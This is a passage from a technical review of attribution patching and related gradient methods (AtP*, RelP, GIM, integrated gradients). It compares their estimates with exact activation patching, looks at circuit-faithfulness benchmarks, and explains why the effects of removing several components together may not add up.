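| Neurons, patched before the activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% | – |
| Whole MLP layers | – | – | 45.6% |
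| Residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% | – |

The errors for heads are about a tenth of those for the residual stream, which is consistent with Nanda's argument. Patching neurons after the activation function instead of before it cuts the error to about an eighth, so the error depends on more than size.

However, the median error over all heads can be low even when the errors on the important heads are large. On similar factual prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the average error on the five heads with the largest effects was 69 percent of the range of exact effects. Someone who saw only the 4.1 percent figure would be badly misled about the heads researchers are most likely to write about.

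For large components, Nanda recommends treating the normalisation factor as a constant in the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues worked out when this improves the estimate, using a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. In the earlier example, where the patch turned a vector from east to north without changing its length, holding the factor constant gives exactly the right answer. In general, it improves the estimate when the patched vector has about the same length as the original or points more than 60 degrees away from it. It often makes the estimate worse when the two vectors are close together, as they usually are when the patch changes only one head or neuron.

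The same kind of component can behave differently in different models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching on models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was only 0.089. The p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 comparisons, which is enough to rule out a strong correlation. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the exact effect was negative. For other changes, the two methods agreed reasonably well in early layers, but attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

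### A weak correlation that still found the circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They wanted to recover circuits, the small sets of edges that carry out a task. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks: IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a later year to complete a sentence about how long a war lasted.

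The existing automated method, ACDC, measures the effect of each of the network's edges in turn by activation patching and removes those that hardly affect the output. Syed and colleagues instead ranked all the edges by the absolute value of their attribution patching estimates and kept the top ones. Their method recovered the known circuits better on two of the three tasks and on average.

They then compared estimated and exact effects on the documentation task, which used a model small enough to test exhaustively. The R² was only 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. They took the slope to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

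The slope is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the slope is 0.53 and the correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. The estimates and the exact effects were therefore about equally spread out, and the slope was low mainly because the correlation was low.

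Some of the largest estimates were too big. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation on one of these edges from its clean value to its corrupted value. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overstated the full change. Other edges with unusually large estimates behaved the same way.

Such poor estimates can still identify a circuit. For example, suppose a network has ten edges, and three of them, A, B and C, form the circuit.

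| Edge | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| The other seven | 0 | 0 |

The R² is 0.28, and the estimates rank the three circuit edges in reverse order. But the top three estimates still belong to those edges. This is enough to recover the circuit, which only requires separating its edges from the rest. The real estimates for IOI separated them fairly well. Only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates larger than 0.25 in absolute value.

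R² compares the estimates with exact effects, while the recovery test compares them with circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. ACDC's exact measurements don't guarantee a better match to those circuits. ACDC removes edges as it goes, so earlier removals can change the measured effects of later edges, whereas the estimates all describe the intact network.

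### Saturated attention and the softmax repair

Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives, important components that the estimate ranks too low, because these are harder to catch than overestimates. They developed a fix for each of the two causes described earlier, saturated attention and cancelling pathways.

When a patch changes a query or key, attribution patching approximates the softmax and everything after it with one slope. The repair calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them:

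Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the weight on position j before the patch and a′ⱼ the weight after it.

If a head puts 98.2 percent of its weight on one of two tokens and a patched key reduces this to 50 percent, the weight changes as in the earlier logistic example, where x goes from 4 to 0. If the output changes by 2 for each unit of weight on that token, plain attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × (−0.071) = −0.14. The repaired estimate is 2 × (−0.482) = −0.96, which is exact if the rest of the network is linear.

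For queries, the repair combines the patched queries with the original keys, which takes about as much compute as the model's normal attention step. For keys, redoing the softmax separately for each one would be slow on long prompts, because every key can affect the attention of every later position. The repair avoids this by using the fact that changing one key's score leaves the ratios between the other weights the same. If three weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a patch cuts the largest to 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the same three-to-one ratio, giving 0.6 and 0.2. With this shortcut, repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

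### Cancelling pathways and dropped gradients

The other repair deals with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues call it GradDrop. It runs one backward pass for each layer of the model, and in each pass it sets the gradient through that layer to zero. This removes every pathway that runs through the layer and leaves the others alone. The score is

(1/(L − 1)) Σₗ |∇fₗ · δ|,

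where L is the number of layers and ∇fₗ is the gradient without layer l. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

In the earlier example, a component had a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, but the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect was −0.99, so the estimated total was 0.01 instead of 0.10. Suppose the model has 21 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 19 gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0.19)/20, or about 0.06. This is still below the true effect, but it is about six times the original estimate and may be high enough for the component to be tested.

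GradDrop averages absolute values, so the score loses its sign. It can also exaggerate the effect of a component whose pathways really do cancel, although Kramár and colleagues argue that large exaggerations are unlikely. The main drawback is the extra backward passes, but sharing calculations between them reduces their number from L to about L/2.

### Experiments on Pythia models

AtP\* combines the two fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored neurons in one set of experiments and attention queries, keys, values and head outputs in another, treating each position in the text separately.

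The comparison covered three single pairs of prompts. In the first, the model had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. The second was an IOI pair, and the third consisted of two unrelated passages. The comparison also included averages across 120 IOI pairs and across 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". The output was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

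They measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest exact effects, testing components in order of their estimates and counting the compute spent on the estimates. They compared attribution patching with four alternatives that don't use gradients:

- testing components in random order
- patching random groups and comparing the average effect of groups with and without each component
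- patching fixed blocks of components, then testing individual components in the blocks with the largest effects
- patching large blocks first, then repeatedly splitting the blocks with the largest effects until only single components are left

Plain attribution patching beat all of them, and AtP\* usually found the last few important components sooner. The softmax repair made the largest difference for attention. GradDrop found some neurons with large effects that plain attribution patching had missed, but its extra passes lowered its score on a measure that heavily weights finding the top few components. The misses mattered much less when the target was 90 percent of the important components instead of all of them, so only a small minority of these components were hard to find.

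Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts. This is useful because matched prompts change fewer activations, which could have made the estimate look better than it usually is.

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. When averaging over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. These recommendations are for finding important components. Kramár and colleagues didn't check how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the exact effects, so their results are compatible with the weak correlation that Syed and colleagues reported.

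### RelP: replacing the gradient

The repairs in AtP\* keep the ordinary gradient for most of the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace it throughout. Their method takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass follows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for feature attribution. The rules treat some quantities as constants:

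| Part of the network | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the scaling factor constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Smooth activation functions | Use the output divided by the input as the slope |
| Products of two activations | Halve the gradient |

The rule for activation functions uses the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point. For the SiLU function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), this slope is 0.73 at x = 1, while the gradient is 0.93. When x goes from 1 to 0, the function falls by 0.73, so the rule is exact and the gradient overestimates the change. But when x goes from 1 to 2, the function rises by 1.03, so the rule's estimate of 0.73 is less accurate than the gradient's estimate of 0.93.

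Halving has the same limitation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) uses halving in its method and illustrates it with a query of 4X and a key of 5X, whose product is 20X². At X = 3, the product is 180 and the gradient is 120. The gradient therefore predicts a change of 360 when X is set to zero, which is twice the true change, so halving gives the right answer. But when X changes only from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient estimate is 12 and the halved estimate is 6. Both rules are therefore better suited to replacing an activation with zero than to replacing it with a similar value from another prompt.

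Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models with 100 IOI prompt pairs. Its results correlated better with activation patching than those of plain attribution patching did, especially for MLP layers and the residual stream. For MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

That comparison covers one task and large components, where plain attribution patching was already known to work poorly. A few bad estimates, perhaps for the first MLP layer, could also bring a Pearson correlation close to zero. But they would not explain why RelP's correlation was so high on the same components, so the improvement is probably real.

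Holding attention weights constant gives a score of zero to all queries and keys, and to any component that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend. The IOI experiments covered attention outputs, MLP layers and the residual stream, so they didn't test the queries and keys that the softmax repair was designed for.

### GIM: estimating a joint effect

Edin and colleagues developed GIM (gradient interaction modifications) because activation patching itself can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If a patch suppresses the attention score of one token, the softmax moves the weight to the other and the output stays the same, an effect they call attention self-repair. The output changes only if the patch suppresses both scores.

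The gradient behaves in the same way. If gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to the weight aⱼ, the slope with respect to the score behind that weight is

aⱼ Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0, this is zero for both tokens that matter. It isn't a linearisation error, because the exact effect of suppressing either token alone is also zero. Edin and colleagues want a score for what would happen if several parts changed together, so they modify the backward pass in three ways:

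- They raise the softmax's temperature, which makes the attention weights more equal, so that tokens carrying different information keep the sum from vanishing.
- They hold the normalisation factor constant, because normalisation otherwise amplifies the remaining components when one of them shrinks.
- They divide the gradient by the number of inputs wherever the network multiplies activations.

GIM was the best method on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whole groups of edges. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with activation patching of single heads. GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For six of these combinations, the table gives the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

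| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 89.5% |

GIM had the lower error on only one task, choosing a later year in GPT-2 Small, and even there it found fewer of the five most important heads (67 percent versus 70 percent).

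Zhang and Wang conclude that accuracy for circuit edges and for single components are separate goals. GIM's design supports this, because a head's exact effect includes any compensation by the rest of the network, and GIM deliberately removes some of that compensation from its estimate. Dividing gradients at every product could add to the error, since patches between similar prompts are often very different from setting an activation to zero.

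In a smaller comparison in the same paper, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM instead reduced the typical error from 4.4 to 2.6 percent for attention heads and from 35.2 to 31.4 percent for neurons patched before the activation function. These figures cover components with effects of all sizes, so GIM may improve estimates for the many small effects while worsening them for the few largest. Zhang and Wang describe changing only the softmax step in their implementation of GIM, so it may not include all three modifications.

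The same small comparison found an error of 2.9 percent for AtP\* on heads. This is weak evidence about AtP\*, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components that move to a different region of the activation function, whereas the original drops one layer at a time.

### Sparse features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can then patch one feature at a time.

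Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from such features, used integrated gradients to estimate the effects more accurately, which required more computation. In Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits of similar quality for subject–verb agreement without the extra computation.

Plain attribution patching can be very accurate for single features. Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching on 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, using about 2,500 features with measurable effects in each of two layers. The correlations were 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. These features are parts of the residual stream, and attribution patching works poorly when the whole stream is patched. The contrast fits Nanda's argument about size, since patching one feature changes only a small part of the stream.

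This result covers one task and one small model. Exact tests can also remain practical with a larger dictionary, because most features are inactive on any given input and patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect. Kramár and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active features per position for a layer of 500 neurons, so there are fewer features than neurons to test.

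### How the exact effect depends on the test

Activation patching measures the exact effect of one particular intervention on a component, but the component has no single exact effect. Zhang and colleagues, citing Zhang and Nanda among others, note that the results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt, define a component and measure the output. The results also depend on the direction of patching.

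The corrupted prompt determines which parts of the computation patching can detect. In Nanda's IOI pair, both prompts contain two names and require the model to choose between them. Patching can therefore reveal how the model tracks which name appears twice, but not how it recognises that the next word should be a name, because that doesn't differ between the prompts. Replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Charlie", or using random words would let patching detect other parts of the computation.

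The choice of corruption also affects the estimate's accuracy. The table gives Zhang and Wang's median errors for attribution patching on attention heads, using each of three sources of replacement activations.

| Model and prompts | Same prompt with a random token | Another prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, general test | 7.4% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Pythia-1B, general test | 42.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
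| GPT-2 Small, IOI | – | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | – | 13.3% | 9.4% |

No source consistently gave the lowest error. The 42.6 percent figure comes from only 320 measurements with unusually large activation changes, so it reflects the size of those changes more than random tokens in general.

Reversing the direction can change which components matter. Denoising, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising tests whether the component is necessary for it. Nanda illustrates the difference with two components, A and B, in a circuit that needs either one or both:

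| Circuit | Effect of patching clean A into the corrupted run | Effect of patching corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | Restores the answer | None |
| Both A and B are needed | None | Destroys the answer |

A linear estimate can match the exact effect whether the clean run or the corrupted run is patched. Suppose a circuit needs both A and B, so its output is A × B, and each component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope with respect to A is 0 on the corrupted run and 1 on the clean run. The estimated and exact effects of patching A are therefore both 0 when starting from the corrupted run, and both −1 when starting from the clean run. But someone who took the gradient on the corrupted run and then patched the clean run would compare an estimate of 0 with an effect of −1, and could wrongly blame linearisation for a gap caused by the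 mismatched starting points.

The choice of output metric affects both the exact test and the gradient. Nanda prefers the logit difference for IOI because it is nearly linear in the final residual stream and cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. But damage can look like recovery under this metric. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, a patch that leaves the model with no preference gives 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Log probability has a related problem. If a patch lowers the logit for "Rome" without changing the one for "Paris", the probability of "Paris" still rises, although the patch supplied no information about Paris.

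Attribution patching fails with some metrics. The ACDC paper recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every edge a score of zero, however large the edge's exact effect. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

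The choice among metrics that avoid this problem seems to matter less. Kramár and colleagues found that estimated and exact rankings in Pythia-12B agreed to a similar degree with each of three metrics. Zhang and Wang patched 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, before the activation function, and measured errors of 33.3 percent with the correct token's logit, 38.9 percent with the logit difference and 40.9 percent with log probability. The confidence intervals overlap, but the order is plausible because log probability adds one more softmax between the patched activation and the output.

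## When several inputs, examples or components are removed together

Many uses of attribution involve removing a group at once, such as every text from one publisher or every connection outside a circuit. Researchers usually predict the group's effect by adding up the individual scores. The prediction can fail because the scores are wrong, or because the effect of removing the group differs from the sum of the individual effects. The second problem remains even when every score is exact.

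### Why exact effects may not add up

Take two outputs that depend on a and b, both of which start at 1. Removing either one sets it to 0.

| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a and b both equal 1, and removing either one sets it to 0. If the output is their product, removing one already reduces it to 0, and removing the other changes nothing more. Adding the two separate effects therefore counts the same loss twice. If the output is their maximum, a and b are backups for each other, and the output falls only when both are removed.

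For the product, both slopes are 1 at the starting point, so each first-order estimate is exactly right for removing that input alone, and the error in the joint estimate comes entirely from adding them. The maximum has a kink where a = b, and software that splits the slope equally between tied inputs gives each an estimate of −0.5. Both estimates are wrong, since removing either input alone has no effect, but they add up to the true joint effect of −1.

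For a smooth function, the Taylor expansion identifies what the sum leaves out. If δᵢ is the change to item i and Hᵢⱼ is the part of the Hessian that links items i and j, the joint effect is

Δ = Σᵢ ∇ᵢf·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + R.

The first two sums also appear in the separate effects. The third sum contains the off-diagonal terms, which describe how removing item i changes the slope for item j. For the product, this sum is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, which corrects the prediction from −2 to −1. For the maximum, the second derivatives are zero on both sides of the kink and don't exist at the kink, so the Hessian can't be used to detect the redundancy.

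Measuring the interaction between every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 joint removals. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and the 22,720 filters in the image classifier that Shah and colleagues studied form about 258 million. Zhang and Wang say that computing all the off-diagonal terms takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. They note that these terms affect measures of whole circuits but not the ranking of components by their separate effects. Checking one planned removal is much easier, because carrying it out once gives its total effect, though it doesn't show which items interact.

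Zhang, Han and colleagues describe the Shapley value, a common way to account for interactions between features or between training examples. It averages an item's effect over all subsets of the other items. Because n items have 2ⁿ subsets, practical methods have to approximate this average. The Shapley values of a and b are 0.5 each for both the product and the maximum. They add up to the right total, but they don't show whether the two items need each other or can replace each other.

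### Copies of a fact in a document

A company report might give the same figure in a chart, in the paragraph below it and in a summary. A model that reads the whole report can still answer a question about the figure if any one of these is removed. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens. They took questions that a model answered correctly and where the fact also appeared at least once outside the region a benchmark marked as its source. They then masked either the marked region or every place where they had found the fact.

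| Model | Questions | Still correct, marked region masked | Still correct, every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

The last two columns differ by 41 to 56 percentage points. For that share of the questions, the answer depended on the fact, but masking one region made it look as if it didn't. A perfect gradient estimate of the effect of masking that region would have been just as misleading. When the fact appeared only in the marked region, just 11 to 33 percent of answers survived, so the copies probably explain why more answers survived when the fact was repeated. The samples are small, and GPT-6.1 Sol still answered more than half of the questions with every known copy masked, perhaps from memory or from copies that the annotators missed.

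About a fifth of the questions in one benchmark had such a copy, as did about half of those on financial reports. Yuan and colleagues also searched for copies automatically and masked them as a set, which closed 78 percent of the gap between masking the marked region and masking every annotated copy. But no combination of masks can show which copy the model used.

For other inputs, the effects of removal are much closer to additive. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scored the sentences in a language model's context by deleting random subsets and fitting a linear function to the results. In one example with 98 sentences, two were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects. Across three datasets, scores fitted to only 32 random deletions predicted the results of joint deletions at least as well as exact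 leave-one-out scores did.

Their linear function predicts the log-odds of the response, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p. Effects that add up in log-odds may not add up in probability. Suppose the log-odds start at 4, each of two deletions lowers them by 2, and both together lower them by 4. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88 after one deletion and to 0.50 after both. The separate effects on probability sum to 0.20, but the joint effect is 0.48. Yuan and colleagues recorded only whether the answer stayed correct, so some of their cases might also look closer to additive on a finer scale.

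### Questions about pairs and triplets

Sometimes the researcher wants to find the combinations themselves. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for interactions among more than 1,000 input features. With n features, existing methods need on the order of nᵈ operations to find interactions among up to d of them. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and it can fail when that assumption is wrong.

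Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, studied transformers that classify jets, the narrow sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Physicists describe the shape of a jet with energy correlators. The two-particle version adds up

zᵢ zⱼ θᵢⱼ

over all pairs of particles, where zᵢ is particle i's share of the jet's transverse momentum and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two particles. Each term is a product, so it vanishes if either particle is missing. A list with one score per particle can't show which pairs matter, and a list of pairs can't distinguish a genuine three-particle pattern from three unrelated pairs.

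For each jet, Laatu and colleagues made 50,000 small random changes to the particles and fitted a smooth surrogate function to the resulting changes in the network's output. They measured the interaction within each pair of particles by the surrogate's mixed second derivative (an off-diagonal Hessian entry) and within each triplet by a third derivative. They compared these interactions with the pairs' and triplets' contributions to the energy correlators. For pairs in two-pronged jets, the rank correlation was about 0.3 in the Particle Transformer, a network designed for jets, and about zero in a standard transformer. For triplets in three-pronged jets, the correlation in the Particle Transformer was weaker but still positive.

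Part of that contrast is unsurprising, because the Particle Transformer receives the distances between particles as inputs. The surrogate also fitted the standard transformer less well, which could have lowered its correlation. Despite the title, Laatu and colleagues changed input particles, not internal components. They posed a question that additive scores cannot answer, but they didn't remove groups of particles or test additive scores, so the study doesn't show how badly such scores would predict the effect of a joint removal.

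### Groups of training examples

Influence functions estimate a group's effect on a test loss by adding up the estimated effects of its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these estimates with logistic regression on five datasets. They chose 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the examples, and retrained the model without each group in turn. To make the test difficult, they chose many groups whose members had similar features or all pushed a prediction in the same direction.

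The estimated and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates were often far off in size. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

The estimates are too small because an influence function uses the curvature of the loss on all the data. Removing a group also removes its share of that curvature, so the parameters move further than the estimate predicts. For k identical copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derive a better approximation of the effect on a test prediction:

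(sum of the k influences) / (1 − kh),

where h is the share of the curvature that each copy supplies in the relevant direction. The approximation is exact for a quadratic loss.

Suppose there are ten copies and h is 0.09. Removing one copy has 1/0.91, or about 1.10, times the estimated effect, so the influence function is 9 percent too low. Removing all ten has 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, times the estimated effect, so the influence function is 90 percent too low. Measuring each copy's effect exactly would hardly help. The sum of the ten exact effects would still be 89 percent too low because each copy has little effect while the others remain, as with the copies of a fact in a report.

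The estimates can also rank groups incorrectly if some groups contain many near-copies and others don't. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the influence estimates had little correlation with this more accurate approximation, or had the opposite sign. The high correlations therefore depend on the data. They were somewhat lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, for naturally occurring groups in a language dataset, each containing the examples one crowdworker had written.

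Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. In the exact-gradient tests described earlier, removing more examples made the predictions less accurate for a CIFAR-10 classifier but not for a fine-tuned language model. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, which form more than three million pairs, so even tiny interactions between images could add up.

### Backup components and fitted scores

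Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle still breaks when either throw is removed, so testing one removal at a time would suggest that neither throw broke the bottle.

If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup. Some attention heads in language models are also backups, and contribute much more once another head has been removed. Researchers can look for them by removing the components they already know about and retesting the rest. Components that are fully redundant at the same time are harder to find because there is no obvious one to remove first. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model and thought that components with similar effects usually each add something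 measurable. Patching in the opposite direction can reveal some redundant components, as in the earlier comparison of noising and denoising.

COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, fits its scores directly to the results of joint removals, using 100,000 of them for the ImageNet classifier. Each score therefore reflects the average effect of removing a filter when about 5 percent of the others are also missing, whereas a leave-one-out score reflects the effect of removing it from an otherwise intact network. This probably explains why COAR predicted the effects of joint removals better than exact leave-one-out scores did in the earlier comparison (correlations of 0.65 and 0.34).

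The fitted coefficients depend on the size of the removals, but not very strongly. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Shah and colleagues fitted them to removals of 10 percent. The correlation was 0.74 for new removals of that size, 0.70 for 12.5 percent and 0.68 for 15 percent.

The coefficients also helped choose which components to remove. Removing eight of the 22,720 filters lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent, with little change in overall accuracy. Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier on data in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy to 37 percent, and removing 25 filters raised it to 84 percent. These edits only require finding a group of components with a large effect in the right direction, which is easier than predicting the size of that effect.

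### Do high-scoring edges make a faithful circuit?

Testing a circuit means removing nearly everything else in the network at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full network. To compare scoring methods, they build circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring edges and measure the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better.

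The last column of the table comes from a model they trained to contain a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so higher is better.

| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
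| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learning which edges to keep together | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Exact patching gave the best circuits in GPT-2 Small but much worse ones than attribution patching in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed. Using too few examples would add noise, which should pull the score in the last column towards 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28 there, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the low score. Learning jointly which edges to keep accounts for interactions between them. This method beat exact patching in three of the four columns, though it wasn't the best overall.

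*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants to a competition on the same benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. Both techniques can reduce noise in the scores without dealing with interactions directly.

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined an IOI circuit in GPT-2, which recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference in the original study. Removing edges instead of whole components raised the median recovery well above 100 percent. Removing activations at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, lowered the scores.

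The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the denominator, the full model's logit difference, is close to zero. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000 percent.

Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer that implements a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt, so replacing its activation with one from another prompt has no effect. Setting the activation to zero, however, removes information the program needs. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on which replacement is used. Earlier researchers had run three circuit-finding methods using activations from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit defined by setting activations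 to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, including one based on first-order gradients.

The benchmark's tests replace activations with those from another prompt. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.03 (lower is better) when its estimates used the same replacement, but 0.29 when they used average activations. A poor circuit score can therefore come from using a different baseline for the estimates than for the tests.

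### Inferring the accuracy of individual estimates

A joint-removal score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most useful comparison is the score obtained by adding up the exact individual effects in the same way and testing the sums on the same groups. A difference between the two scores is informative about the gradient estimates if it is larger than sampling error.

| Gradient estimates' joint score | Exact effects' joint score | What follows for the individual estimates |
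|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing, because interactions or noise could lower both scores |
| Low | High | Many of them, or a few important ones, are wrong |
| High | High | Their sums are useful for groups like these, but single estimates may still be wrong |
| High | Low | They differ from the exact individual effects, perhaps in a way that captures some interactions |

In Qwen-2.5, attribution patching found better circuits than the exact scores did, which resembles the last row. But those exact scores were noisy because they came from fewer examples, so the gradient estimates may have been closer to the average exact effects than the exact scores were.

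A high joint score is weak evidence about any one item because errors can cancel within a group, as they do in the estimates for max(a, b). A claim about one item therefore requires testing that item alone. If removing it appears to have no effect, it is worth removing it together with its most likely substitutes, such as other statements of the same fact, near-copies of the training example or heads that attend to the same token.

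## Averaging the gradient along a path

Most of the gradient estimates described so far use only the slopes at the point where the change begins. Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes at many points between the old value and the new one. For a change to one item, this average gives the exact effect if there are enough points. When many items change together, the method divides their joint effect among them, and an item's share can differ greatly from the effect of removing that item alone.

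### From slopes to the exact effect

Let t go from 0 to 1, so that u + tδ moves in a straight line from the starting value to the new one. Along the way, the output changes at the rate ∇f(u + tδ)·δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these rates gives the total change:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(u + tδ)·δ dt.

The exact effect is therefore δ multiplied by the average gradient along the path. The first-order estimate uses the gradient at t = 0 in place of that average.

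In practice, one divides the path into steps and computes one gradient per step. For the logistic function from x = 0 to x = 4, four steps of length 1 have midpoints 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, where the slopes are 0.2350, 0.1491, 0.0701 and 0.0285. The slopes sum to 0.4827, close to the exact change of 0.4820, while the gradient at x = 0 gave an estimate of 1.0. Going from 4 to 0 uses the same midpoints, so the estimate is just as accurate, while the gradient at x = 4 missed 85 percent of the change.

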